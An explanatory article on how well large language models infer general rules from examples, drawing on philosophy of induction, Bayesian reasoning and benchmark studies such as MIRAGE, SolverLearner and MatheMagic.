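# Inductive reasoning in large language models: how well they infer general rules from a few examples

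## What is inductive reasoning, and what does it mean for a language model to do it?

Inductive reasoning, or induction, is the inference of a general rule from particular observations. For example, someone who has eaten a certain kind of bread many times and found it nourishing each time concludes that all bread of that kind is nourishing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* opens with this example, which comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. The conclusion goes beyond the evidence, so it can be false even if every observation is true. The next loaf could be poisonous even after a hundred good ones.

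Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often face tasks like this. For example, a user might rewrite three names in a spreadsheet as surname and initial, then ask the model to complete the column without stating the rule. The model may infer the rule from the three examples, or it may produce the right answers without inferring the rule. Much of the research tries to distinguish between these two cases.

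### Induction, deduction and abduction

Deduction derives what must follow from premises. If all swans are white and this bird is a swan, then this bird is white. The inference is valid even though the first premise is false. Abduction infers an explanation. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), you walk into the kitchen one morning, find a plate, breadcrumbs and an empty milk carton on the table, and conclude that a housemate got up for a midnight snack. A burglar could have eaten there instead, but that explanation is much more contrived.

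The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, in *Deduction, Induction, and Hypothesis* (1878), described three kinds of inference in terms of a rule, a case and a result. For example, the rule might be that every bean in a bag is white, the case that a handful of beans came from that bag, and the result that the handful is white. Deduction infers the result from the rule and the case. Induction infers the rule from the case and the result. The handful came from the bag and is white, so perhaps every bean in the bag is white. Abduction, which Peirce called "hypothesis", infers the case from the rule and the result. Every bean in the bag is white and so is the handful, so perhaps the handful came from that bag.

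Researchers disagree about how to distinguish induction from abduction. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's account, "all elephants are grey" is an abductive conclusion if someone reaches it because it would best explain a long run of grey elephants. He and Chen (2025), in *From Reasoning to Learning*, a survey of work on language models, use "abduction" for forming a hypothesis and "induction" for testing it against new evidence. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, cover both in a single test because both look for hypotheses that explain observations. Most experimenters use "induction" more simply, to mean the step from specific instances to a general conclusion, as Zhu, Xue and colleagues (2023) do in *Large Language Models can Learn Rules* and Mondorf and Plank (2024) do in *Beyond Accuracy*. Most tests of language models target this step.

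New information can overturn an inductive conclusion even if all the earlier observations were correct. He and Chen imagine 99 white swans in Texas and then a black one in New York. The black swan disproves "all swans are white", although the 99 earlier sightings were accurate. In deduction, by contrast, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when you add more.

### Why the observations never settle the rule

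A 35-year-old has been under 40 on every birthday so far, but nobody would expect that pattern to continue forever. The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a puzzle about the same difficulty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Call an object "grue" if it is green and observed before a certain date, or blue and not observed before then. Until that date, every emerald examined is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But if the first is true, the next emerald found after that date will be green, and if the second is true, it will be blue.

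If a rule fits a set of observations, changing its prediction for one untried input produces another rule that fits just as well. When the untried inputs are unlimited, so are the rules that fit. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, therefore start from the premise that infinitely many programs fit any finite set of examples. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination. In its trivial form, the rule covers only the observed cases. Zhu and colleagues give the example "if Socrates is a man, Socrates is mortal", which agrees with everything known about Socrates but applies to nobody else.

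So something other than the data must determine which rule the learner infers. One part of it is the hypothesis space, the set of candidate rules the learner considers. The other is the prior, which is how plausible each candidate is before any observations. Computer scientists call these built-in assumptions inductive bias, and a learner cannot do without them. According to the no-free-lunch theorems, if every logically possible sequence of future events gets equal weight, any learning algorithm has an expected error of one half, the same as tossing a coin.

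### One example, worked through

A rule on lists of three numbers, which Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *MIRAGE*, use to illustrate their dataset of artificial puzzles, is small enough to follow by hand. Call the three numbers in the input A, B and C. The first observation is

[3,3,7] → [10,10,7]

The third number stays as it was. For the first two places, at least three rules fit: "A+C" (3+7), "B+C" (also 3+7) and "always 10". Now comes a new input, [3,4,7]. The rule "A+C" predicts 10 in the first two places, "B+C" predicts 11, and "always 10" predicts 10. Nothing in the first observation says which is right. A second observation does the work:

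[2,5,1] → [6,6,1]

Here A+C is 3 and B+C is 6, so "A+C" and "always 10" both fail and only "B+C" is left.

Bayes' rule turns the same steps into arithmetic. It says that

P(rule | observations) = P(observations | rule) × P(rule) / P(observations)

P(rule) is the prior. P(observations | rule), the likelihood, is the probability of seeing these outputs if the rule is true. An exact rule either reproduces the outputs or does not, so its likelihood is 1 or 0. Suppose we think a puzzle-setter is less likely to choose a constant output, and so set the priors at 0.4 for "A+C", 0.4 for "B+C" and 0.2 for "always 10".

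| Rule for the first two places | Prior | After the first observation | Prediction for [3,4,7] | After the second observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 10 | 0 |
| B+C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 11 | 1 |
| always 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 10 | 0 |

The first observation has likelihood 1 under all three rules, so their probabilities don't change. At that stage the best answer for [3,4,7] is 10, because the rules that predict it have a combined probability of 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, although no single rule is more probable than "B+C". The second observation multiplies the three probabilities by 0, 1 and 0, leaving only "B+C" with a nonzero value, 0.4. Dividing by the total, which is also 0.4, gives "B+C" a probability of 1.

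That certainty depends on having considered only three candidates. A fourth could multiply A by −32, B by 12 and C by 10, then add the results. For [3,3,7] this gives −96 + 36 + 70 = 10, and for [2,5,1] it gives −64 + 60 + 10 = 6. It fits both observations, but for [3,4,7] it predicts 22. Its likelihood so far is 1, so only a low prior can keep it improbable. If it starts with a probability of one in a million, it ends with about two and a half in a million, and "B+C" remains far more probable until an observation distinguishes the two rules.

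Long, complicated rules get a low prior because of the preference for simplicity known as Occam's razor. A standard way to make this preference exact is to halve a rule's prior for every extra bit in its description, so a rule whose description is ten bits longer starts with about a thousandth of the weight. The priors therefore depend on the language used to describe the rules. "B+C" is short because addition is a basic operation in ordinary arithmetic. In a language with a short word for grue and none for green, "all emeralds are grue" would be shorter than "all emeralds are green".

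A higher prior also buys something measurable. Suppose that a candidate agrees with the true rule on N inputs drawn at random. Chan and Cotterell use a classical bound which says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of all inputs on which such a candidate goes wrong is no more than

(ln(1/prior) + ln(1/δ)) / N

With 100 inputs and δ = 0.05, a rule with a prior of 0.4 is wrong on at most about 4% of inputs. For a rule with a prior of one in a million, that limit rises to about 17%, so a less plausible rule needs more inputs to reach the same limit.

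Many everyday rules are not exact, and their likelihoods fall between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of an urn with an unknown share of white balls. Assuming every possible share was equally plausible at the start, if someone draws 100 balls, putting each one back, and 90 are white, the chance that the next ball is white is 91/102, or about 0.89. If all 100 were white, the chance would still be only 101/102.

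### What a language model brings to the task

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text and writes by picking one piece after another. Its developers set its internal numbers, called weights, by training it on a very large body of text. When a user puts a few examples of a task into the prompt, the model will often continue in the same way without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Developers train a reasoning model further to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, commonly by rewarding correct answers on problems where a program can check them.

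In a test of induction, the prompt contains the observations, and the model's prior comes from what it learned in training. Chan and Cotterell use this prior explicitly in Bayes' rule. They ask a model for programs that fit the examples and use the probabilities it assigns as the prior, whereas earlier systems relied on narrow, hand-built rule languages. The quality of the prior depends on the model, and they found that poorly calibrated probabilities limited their method's accuracy.

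Before language models, computer scientists worked on induction mainly through inductive logic programming, in which a system builds rules in formal logic from examples. People first had to translate the examples into symbols, and one mislabelled fact could spoil the result. In *Language Models as Inductive Reasoners*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022) proposed writing both the examples and the rules in English. Their dataset, DEER, holds about 1,200 pairs of rules and facts from zoology, botany, geology, astronomy, history and physics. One item describes the Venus flytrap, pitcher plants and sundews, and the model has to infer that a carnivorous plant probably has a trapping structure.

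The main model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and is small by present standards. It proposed rules, and four other models filtered out bad ones. One checked whether the rule agreed with the facts, one whether it was more general than the facts, one whether it was true of the world, and one whether it was trivial. Yang and colleagues noted that this amounts to a rough Bayesian calculation, in which the first two checks stand in for the likelihood and the last two for the prior. In human evaluation, 45% of GPT-J's unfiltered rules were sound, against 9% for a baseline that pasted random fragments of the facts into a template. Filtering with fine-tuned checkers raised the figure to 70%, but also discarded nearly half of the good rules.

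This was weak evidence of induction, and Yang and colleagues later described the work as a preliminary study. DEER consists mostly of common knowledge, so a model that has read about carnivorous plants can produce the rule about traps without using the three descriptions. The study did establish a format, though, and it raised the problem of how to grade a rule that a model states in its own words.

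### Stating the rule and predicting the next case

Researchers now test induction in two ways. In rule statement, the model has to write the rule in words, as a formula or as a program. In case prediction, it has to give the output for a new input. After the two observations in the worked example, the model would have to state "B+C" in a rule-statement test and give [11,11,7] as the output for [3,4,7] in a case-prediction test. Li and colleagues call the two tasks "rule induction" and "example inference" and use the same observations for both.

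Case prediction is easy to mark and measures what most users want, but a model can give the right answer without having inferred the rule. If the new input were [4,4,2], then "A+C" and "B+C" would both give 6, so a model with the wrong rule would still be marked correct. Even when the candidate rules give different outputs, the model may have reached the right one by adjusting the most similar example in the prompt or remembering the puzzle from its training data. Testing more inputs, chosen to be far from the examples, makes it less likely that a model without the rule will get them all right. A wrong answer doesn't show that the model lacks the rule either, since it may have made a mistake in the addition.

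Asking a model to state the rule is a more direct test of induction. A correct general statement covers inputs that nobody has tested, and a reader can inspect it. But it does not show that the model can use the rule. Mondorf and Plank describe experiments by Qiu and colleagues in which models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, could infer rules from data but frequently made mistakes in applying them. A model that fails to state a rule may also still have learned it. People follow rules of grammar that they could not write down. A model that predicts case after case correctly but describes the rule badly may be in a similar position, or it may be predicting without a rule, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

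Stated rules are also hard to mark because the same rule can be worded in many ways. DEER's automatic score compared the model's sentence with a reference sentence, which rewards similar vocabulary. If the model writes its rule as a program instead, no general procedure can decide whether that program and the correct one agree on every input, so Chan and Cotterell compare programs on a finite sample of inputs. In effect, this turns a rule statement into a large batch of case predictions. The computer applies the rule, so arithmetic slips no longer count against the model.

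### When a test is fair

A test of induction is fair only if the observations are enough to identify the rule the marker has in mind. When the solver had seen only [3,3,7] → [10,10,7], they were not. If the marker's rule is "B+C", the expected entry for [3,4,7] is 11, but a perfect Bayesian with the priors in the table would answer 10 and be marked wrong because of a flaw in the test.

Infinitely many rules fit any set of observations, so the observations can only be sufficient within some hypothesis space, or given some preference for short rules. The solver needs to know roughly what that space is. In MIRAGE, "always 10" could never be the answer because the dataset's constants run from 0 to 9, but a model that has not been told this has no reason to exclude it. The filters that Li and colleagues list remove duplicate and trivial observations, but none of them checks that only one rule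 fits the rest. For some classes of rule, theorists can specify a characteristic sample, a set of observations that provably singles out the rule within its class. For DEER, four graduate students checked whether each fact contained enough information to induce its rule, and judged that 95.5% did.

Sun and Saparov generate puzzles whose observations are sufficient to recover the hidden facts. Each puzzle describes an invented world of categories with made-up names such as "wumpus", in which categories have members, properties and subtypes. The generator hides some of the facts and supplies about three observations for each. The model's answer has weak accuracy if it explains every observation, and strong accuracy only if it exactly matches the hidden facts, which are also the simplest explanation.

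A third score, for quality, measures how many observations each hypothesis helps explain. In one example, three hidden facts (Fae is a tiger, all mammals are hairy, all rodents are mammals) explain all the observations, and each fact helps explain three of them. A solver whose hypotheses include "all rats are mammals", "all squirrels are mammals" and "all cats are hairy" can also explain everything, but needs five hypotheses, which help explain an average of two observations each, so the quality score is 2/3. This answer contains no logical error and counts as a failure only because the test treats the simplest explanation as the right one.

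Sun and Saparov compared GPT-5.4 and o3, two reasoning models from OpenAI, with the older Llama 3 70B. Weak accuracy was often close to 100% in worlds with few levels of categories, but strong accuracy was notably lower and fell faster as levels were added. Some of the low-quality answers repeated an observation as its own explanation, like the rule about Socrates that covers only Socrates.

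## How does induction differ from the deduction that mathematics and coding tasks ask for?

In Sun and Saparov's puzzles, a model can explain every observation without making a logical error and still give the wrong answer. This is seldom possible in mathematics and coding problems, where the solver derives a result from given rules and a checker can confirm it.

### One program, three tasks

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on coding problems that the models set for themselves. Each problem gives two of three things, a program, an input and the resulting output, and the solver has to work out the third. A small program that squares a whole number and keeps only the last digit of the result can illustrate this.

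```
def f(n):
    return (n * n) % 10
```

A task is deduction when it gives the program and the input and asks for the output. For example, if the program squares a number and returns the last digit, the input 7 gives 9, because 7 squared is 49. There is one right answer, and running the program confirms it.

In abduction, the solver sees the program and the output, here 9, and has to find an input that produces it. The inputs 3, 7, 13 and 17 all work. Because a correct answer may differ from the input used to set the problem, Zhao and colleagues run the program on the model's proposed input and accept it if the output is right.

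If the program is missing, the task is induction. Suppose the solver sees these pairs:

1 → 1, 2 → 4, 3 → 9

The program above fits all three pairs, and so does plain squaring, which is simpler. A program that computes nothing and just lists the three cases (if the input is 1, return 1, and so on) also fits. A fourth pair, 4 → 6, rules out plain squaring, but a list with four cases still fits.

This matches Peirce's scheme, with the program as the rule, the input as the case and the output as the result. Zhao and colleagues deal with the ambiguity of the induction task by showing the model only half of the pairs and testing its program on the hidden half, which catches programs that merely list cases. They also give the model a short message about the program to narrow the choice. In the example, the message "the answer is always a single digit" would steer a solver away from plain squaring.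 *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026), which reuses the three tasks, calls induction the most challenging of them.

### What a passed check is worth

A checker can examine each line of a formal proof separately, and a proof that passes needs no further evidence. In induction, one failed check is enough to reject a hypothesis, but a passed check shows only that the hypothesis is still possible. For instance, an example that maps 4 to 6 rules out plain squaring, while one that maps 3 to 9 is consistent with squaring but doesn't prove it.

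*CodeARC* (2025) is a benchmark in which models reconstruct 1,114 hidden functions from inputs and outputs. In one case, the hidden function checks whether the items it receives are all different. The model wrote a program that compared the items pair by pair, and it passed every example. Then an automatic tester tried items of a type that Python cannot put into a set. The hidden function uses a set, so it stopped with an error, while the model's program kept running. On its second attempt, the model used a set and got the function right. Its first program was arguably a better way to check for duplicates, and was wrong only because it didn't behave the same way as the hidden function.

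Some tests therefore score more than agreement with the data. *INDUCTION* (2026), a benchmark of formulas in first-order logic, uses a computer to check exactly whether a formula satisfies the given constraints. It also measures bloat, to distinguish compact formulas that generalise from those that only satisfy the constraints.

### Where mathematics and coding do involve induction

Proof by mathematical induction is a form of deduction, despite its name. It shows that a statement holds for 1 and that, if it holds for any positive whole number, it also holds for the next. The statement must therefore hold for every positive whole number. Mathematicians use induction in the ordinary sense earlier, when they form a conjecture from a run of calculations. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39. Someone who had checked all forty cases might expect the pattern to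 continue, but for n = 40 the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

Programmers use induction when they debug. If a program crashes on some files and not on others, they look for what the files that crash it have in common, guess at a cause and run a test that could prove the guess wrong. In programming by example, which Chan and Cotterell also call inductive programming, the whole task is to find the rule. For example, a user rewrites three names in a spreadsheet and asks the computer to do the rest.

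Current models are strong at deduction. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) reports that reasoning models perform strongly on advanced mathematics benchmarks. In its own tests, they were near-perfect on logic problems where everyday reasoning agrees with the textbook rules.

Models that are good at mathematics are not necessarily good at induction. In *MatheMagic*, O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025) changed the rules of arithmetic and had models work out the new rules from examples. In one version, every result is 5 too high, so 123 + 10 = 138. In another, the digits of each number are reversed before the calculation and the digits of the result are reversed after it, so 123 + 10 becomes 321 + 1 = 322, which gives 223. A model that ignores the examples and does ordinary arithmetic scores about 20%, because the old and new rules sometimes give the same answer. With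 64 examples, the general version of Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model from 2024, scored 34.7%. The version with extra training in mathematics scored 20.4%, so the examples hardly helped it.

### SolverLearner: the model finds the rule and a computer applies it

Suppose a model sees that 76 + 76 = 174 and has to add 36 and 33 in the same system. The sums are in base 8, which has only the digits 0 to 7. Six plus six is twelve, or one eight and four, so you write 4 and carry 1. Seven plus seven plus the carried 1 is fifteen, or one eight and seven, which gives 174. By the same method, 36 + 33 = 71. A model that answers 69 has probably failed at induction, missing the rule and adding in base 10. A model that answers 61 may have found the rule but failed at deduction by forgetting to carry. A case-prediction test counts both answers as wrong and doesn't distinguish between the two failures.

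Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Inductive or Deductive?*, built SolverLearner to separate induction from deduction. The model sees eight examples and writes a Python function that captures the rule. A Python interpreter then runs the function on the test questions, so the model never applies the rule itself. For comparison, they also had models answer the questions directly, given either the rule without examples or the eight examples without the rule.

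They tested models on four kinds of task: adding two-digit numbers in five bases, identifying the subject, verb and object in sentences with unusual word orders (such as "bananas bob likes"), placing objects in a room with swapped or rotated compass directions, and decoding words in three ciphers. The main models were versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from late 2023, with Claude 3 Sonnet, from early 2024, as an extra check. With SolverLearner, GPT-4 scored 100% on every variant of all four tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct sums in the addition task.

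| Base | GPT-4, told the base | GPT-4, examples only | GPT-4, SolverLearner | Claude 3 Sonnet, told the base | Claude 3 Sonnet, SolverLearner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.0 | 25.5 | 100 | 71.0 | 0 |
| 9 | 69.7 | 26.8 | 100 | 18.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 99.9 | 54.5 | 100 | 99.6 | 100 |
| 11 | 55.1 | 26.4 | 100 | 33.4 | 9.5 |
| 16 | 81.9 | 43.1 | 100 | 86.8 | 100 |

Cheng and colleagues concluded that deduction is harder for language models than induction. GPT-4's addition scores support this, since it always wrote a correct program but often made mistakes when it was given the base and had to do the sums itself. In a cleaner experiment, they gave GPT-3.5 and the Python interpreter the same program and the same sums. Python got every sum right, while GPT-3.5 got 39.8% right in base 8 and 15.2% in base 11.

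The other models' results support the conclusion less well. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote programs that failed on every sum in base 8, although it got 71% right when told the base. GPT-3.5's programs scored 0 on four of the seven versions of the compass task.

The compass task also understates the models' deductive ability. GPT-4 scored 11.9% with the ordinary compass directions, which it certainly knew. The printed prompt for this condition places the model in the middle of a room 500 units wide, with a chair to the east, but doesn't give the chair's distance. The examples show that objects stand against the walls, and GPT-4 scored 100% once it had seen some, so missing information accounts for part of the gap. Cheng and colleagues also left out chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model works through intermediate steps before answering, so they did not measure the best these models could do with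 a known rule.

### Proposing, testing and refining rules

Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, let models revise their rules. The model proposes up to five hypotheses. A separate program, called a symbolic interpreter, applies each one to the observations and picks the one that fits the most. If that hypothesis still makes mistakes, the model receives them as feedback and tries again, for up to three rounds. In their example, "select the smallest item" fits the first two observations but fails on the last, so the model should revise it to "select the first item".

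They ran this loop on four datasets. In ACRE, the model has to work out which objects set off a machine. In MiniSCAN, it has to infer a grammar from translations of commands in made-up words. In List Functions, it has to find an operation on lists of numbers, and in MiniARC, a change to a coloured five-by-five grid. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which GPT-4 got every new case right.

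| Dataset | GPT-4 answers directly | GPT-4's rules, applied by the interpreter | GPT-4's rules, applied by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACRE | 28.0 | 59.0 | 47.0 |
| MiniSCAN | 0 | 85.0 | 0 |
| List Functions | 39.6 | 61.2 | 50.0 |
| MiniARC | 13.8 | 14.6 | 5.4 |

On every dataset, GPT-4 did worse than the interpreter at applying rules that GPT-4 had written. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 showed the same pattern, with lower scores. Asking GPT-4 to think step by step did not close the gap, and on ACRE it lowered the score from 47% to 25%.

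The drop on MiniSCAN from 85% with an interpreter to 0 when GPT-4 applies its own rules is partly an effect of the scoring, which counts a task only if all ten of its commands are right. GPT-4 applied its rules correctly to 67.6% of individual commands. If its mistakes fell at random, it would get all ten right in only about 2% of tasks (0.676 to the tenth power), so a score of 0 out of 100 is not far from what random mistakes would produce. With the interpreter, 93.3% of commands came out right. Random mistakes at that rate would leave about 50% of tasks without an error, but 85% had none. The interpreter applies each rule exactly as written, so its errors are concentrated in the tasks where the rule is wrong.

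In tests by Qiu and colleagues, GPT-4's rules solved only 14.6% of MiniARC tasks even when Python ran them, so most of the failure lay in finding the rule. Their description of language models as "phenomenal hypothesis proposers" is too strong for results like this one. One MiniARC puzzle works like Tetris, in which a block falls and a completed row disappears. A human volunteer wrote "Drop the object. If a full row is created, delete it", while GPT-4 wrote a list of conditions on each cell and its neighbours.

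GPT-4 also tended to patch a failed hypothesis when it needed a new one. After "remove the value 2" failed, it proposed removing the value 6 if the list contained one and otherwise removing the value 2. It also did worse when observations contained errors. With a single guess, it solved 42.4% of the List Functions tasks when all eight observations were clean, 38.8% when one was corrupted and 12.4% when half were. People's scores also fell, but by less.

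### What the outside program contributes

In SolverLearner, the interpreter runs the rule only after the model has finished. In the loop that Qiu and colleagues built, it also tests hypotheses along the way. GPT-4's rules solved 46% of MiniSCAN tasks with a single guess and no feedback, and 95% with one guess per round and up to three rounds. Some of the model's apparent skill at induction therefore comes from the interpreter.

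Testing a hypothesis is a deductive step. The solver assumes that the rule is true, derives what the output should be and compares it with the observed output. A model that makes mistakes in applying rules will reject good hypotheses and keep bad ones, so poor deduction can lead to poor induction. When GPT-4 had to test hypotheses itself, it solved none of the MiniSCAN tasks, although it also had to apply the final rule.

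The weakness matters less in the many current systems that let the model write and run code, but it remains where a rule is hard to express as a program. *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026) reports a test on small translation puzzles in which models had to state the rules in words, without code. Having the model refine its own rules often gave worse results than asking directly for the answer. The paper's explanation is that putting a pattern into words loses details, and each revision loses more.

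### How hard were the rules?

The claim that induction is the easy half depends heavily on the rules in the test. In the addition task, the model is told that the numbers are in an unknown base, so it only has to find one number, and a single example is enough. If six plus six ends in 4, twelve must be 4 more than the base, so the base is 8. That conclusion is certain given the prompt, which makes the task closer to deduction by elimination than to the induction in Hume's bread example. The word-order task has only six possible orders, and four compass directions can match four unit vectors in only 24 ways.

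Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose such tasks so that only one function would fit, which made the test fair. But they expect that the search would become overwhelming if the model had to consider every rule that could produce the sums, not only a change of base. They showed that GPT-4 could pick the right rule from a small, familiar family and write it as code. Finding out how far this ability extends requires making the rules harder in a controlled way, as in InductionBench, a benchmark that varies the complexity of the hidden rule.

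In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Inductive Reasoning Capabilities and Problem Solving*, Chen, Sætre and Miyao (2024) found that whether GPT-4 was better at applying rules or inferring them depended on the task. They tested it and two older models on sorting polygons into groups, ordering colours by priority and replacing letters in a text. With five solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4 got 98.8% of polygon problems entirely right when applying the rules and 97.2% when inferring them. For colours, it applied the rules correctly in 28.9% of problems and inferred them in 98.8%. This inference was easy because a correctly ordered list of colours more or less gives the priorities. For letters, it applied the rules correctly in 47.3% of problems and inferred them in 21.7%.

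The letter rule is a Caesar cipher that moves each letter three places along the alphabet, so A becomes D. Cheng and colleagues' example of a Caesar cipher uses the same shift. GPT-4 scored 100% on their version, where it had to write a program, and a program for this rule needs little more than the number 3. Chen and colleagues marked the replacement for each letter separately, and GPT-4 got 93.8% of these right but rarely the whole set. GPT-4 therefore looks perfect at inducing this rule in one study and poor in the other, largely because it had to answer in different forms.

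Chen and colleagues also argue that inductive reasoning in practice includes checking rules that may be wrong and revising them when new evidence arrives, as well as inducing them. Without solved examples, GPT-4 correctly judged whether a set of letter rules was right 50.7% of the time, which is about chance, and examples raised this to 84.2%. It was much better at noticing that new results required an additional rule, with at least 95% correct on all three tasks.

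### Newer models

All these results come from models of 2022 to early 2024, and models have since become much better at applying rules. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this ability separately from inferring rules. They gave models a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words, then a series of words, and had them keep a running total. The task only requires looking up each number and adding it. DeepSeek-V3, answering without intermediate reasoning, failed within four steps. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model related to it, managed more than 100 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

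Small gains in reliability explain much of this. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is about

ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, and one that is right 99.9% of the time has an even chance of completing 693. The real pattern is less regular, because models without a reasoning stage made more errors once their earlier errors were in the prompt. Reasoning models largely avoided this. Older models can also fail to apply a rule they have been given. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, was told to scan a list from left to right and report whether all its numbers were positive, but its accuracy collapsed as the lists grew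 longer.

O'Brien and colleagues found that induction was harder than deduction, the opposite of what Cheng and colleagues concluded. Their models, which included GPT-5, had to apply the altered arithmetic themselves. GPT-5 scored 96.4% with 512 examples and a statement of the rule, and 87.2% with the examples alone. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and older model, scored 76.9% and 47.2%. The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In Cheng and colleagues' addition task, GPT-4 also scored lower when it had only examples than when it knew the base, and the order reversed only when Python did the sums. Lower scores are to be expected without the rule, because the model has less information and must first infer the rule.

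GPT-5 missed 3.6% of the problems when it had both the rule and the examples, which is a rough measure of its mistakes in applying rules. When it had only the examples, its error rate rose by 9.2 percentage points. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 23.1% and 29.7 points. GPT-5 was better at both applying rules and inferring them, and most of its errors without the rule came from having to infer it. O'Brien and colleagues note that more than one rule can fit even a large set of examples, so some of these errors may not reflect a failure of induction.

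Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, found a similar shift with three reasoning models, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The models had to state the rule behind a grid puzzle and also produce the output grid. In more than 90% of the cases they examined, the grid followed from the stated rule, whether or not the rule was right. This is an easier test than the one GPT-4 failed in 2023, because the models gave the rule and the grid in a single answer and did not have to apply the rule later to new inputs. Still, the result suggests that these models mostly follow the rules they state.

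When the grids were given as text, errors came more often from the rules the models proposed. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the code number of their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong output for the new grid. When the puzzles were given as images, the models again had major trouble applying the rules. o3's accuracy fell from 77.1% with text to 5.6% with images, even though many of the rules the models stated for images were the intended ones.

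Recent models still do better on single cases than on whole tasks, as in Qiu and colleagues' results. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) gave recent open-weight models 1,600 new grid puzzles, each with three examples and ten test inputs. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, produced the right grid 63% of the time, but every model got all ten right in fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If Qwen's mistakes were spread randomly across the test inputs, it would get all ten right in only about 1% of puzzles, so it does seem to have a reliable rule for some of them. For the rest, the scores don't show whether it applied a correct rule badly or used a rule that works only for some inputs.

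There is little evidence on whether induction or deduction is harder for the newest models. *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B scored 33% on a set of symbolic deduction problems, 55% on induction and 16% on abduction. But each score comes from a different set of problems, so the model may have scored lower on deduction than on induction because the deduction problems were harder. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of abductive reasoning, found few experiments that test the same models with the same methods on more than one kind of reasoning. *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026) does report that models find it hard to induce grammatical features when they cannot recall the language, even if they don't have to apply the rule.

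Stating a rule and using it are less closely linked in models than in people. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) tested both abilities in text games with hidden rules. The correlation between how well players stated the rules and how efficiently they played was 0.85 among people and 0.54 among models, where 1 would be a perfect match. Li and colleagues' MIRAGE also found a gap between stating rules and using them.

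## Do models answer from a rule or from the most similar example?

In neighbour-based answering, a model can predict new cases without finding the rule by adapting the most similar example in the prompt. Suppose it has seen [3,3,7] → [10,10,7] and the new input is [3,4,7]. Only the middle number has changed, increasing by one, so the model might add one to each of the first two outputs and answer [11,11,7]. This is correct, even though the model hasn't worked out that each of those outputs is the sum of the second and third inputs. This shortcut would be little help with [9,1,4], which doesn't resemble the example.

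Li and colleagues argue that language models mostly answer from similar examples rather than from a rule. They call the models "poor rule-based reasoners" and "good neighbor-based reasoners". Their main evidence comes from MIRAGE, which tests how well a model states the rule and predicts a case from the same observations.

### How MIRAGE works

Each rule in MIRAGE applies one of five operations to randomly chosen positions in a list of numbers. The table shows an example of each operation applied to the list [2,5,1].

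| Operation | What it does | Example output |
|---|---|---|
| Add | puts the sum of some numbers in a position | [2,7,1] |
| Copy | copies one number over another | [2,2,1] |
| Map | multiplies a number by a constant and adds another (here 3 and 1) | [2,16,1] |
| Pad | fills positions with a constant (here 4) | [2,4,4] |
| Swap | exchanges numbers | [1,5,2] |

The inputs are single digits, so the arithmetic is easy. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all scored 100% when they only had to do the arithmetic.

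The same puzzle can appear as a list, a short story (for example, about someone who trades chairs, tables and pens at a market), the inputs and outputs of a Python function, or a string of letters, where joining letters replaces addition.

Li and colleagues gave five models, none of them reasoning models, five observations per puzzle. The table shows how often the three stronger models stated the rule correctly and how often they predicted new cases correctly on list puzzles, both as percentages.

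| Length of list | GPT-4, rules | GPT-4, cases | GPT-4o, rules | GPT-4o, cases | Claude 3.5, rules | Claude 3.5, cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47 | 68 | 41 | 68 | 44 | 79 |
| 5 | 58 | 63 | 35 | 58 | 22 | 65 |
| 8 | 46 | 42 | 33 | 42 | 24 | 46 |

Claude 3.5 correctly predicted 79% of the new cases for lists of three numbers but correctly stated only 44% of the rules. Llama 2 13B, a much weaker model, predicted 26% and stated 1%. GPT-4 showed this gap less consistently. The gap was only 5 points on lists of five numbers, and on lists of eight GPT-4 stated a higher percentage of the rules than it predicted of the cases. Every model was worst at predicting cases when the problems were written as stories. On stories with eight quantities to track, GPT-4o predicted 17% of the cases and stated 16% of the rules.

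### Is it just harder to state a rule?

The scores would also differ if the models had found the rules but struggled to write them down. When Li and colleagues put five solved problems in the prompt, GPT-4o stated 63% of the list rules correctly, up from 46%, while its prediction accuracy stayed at 76%. The gap shrank from 30 points to 13, so more than half of it seems to have come from unfamiliarity with stating rules.

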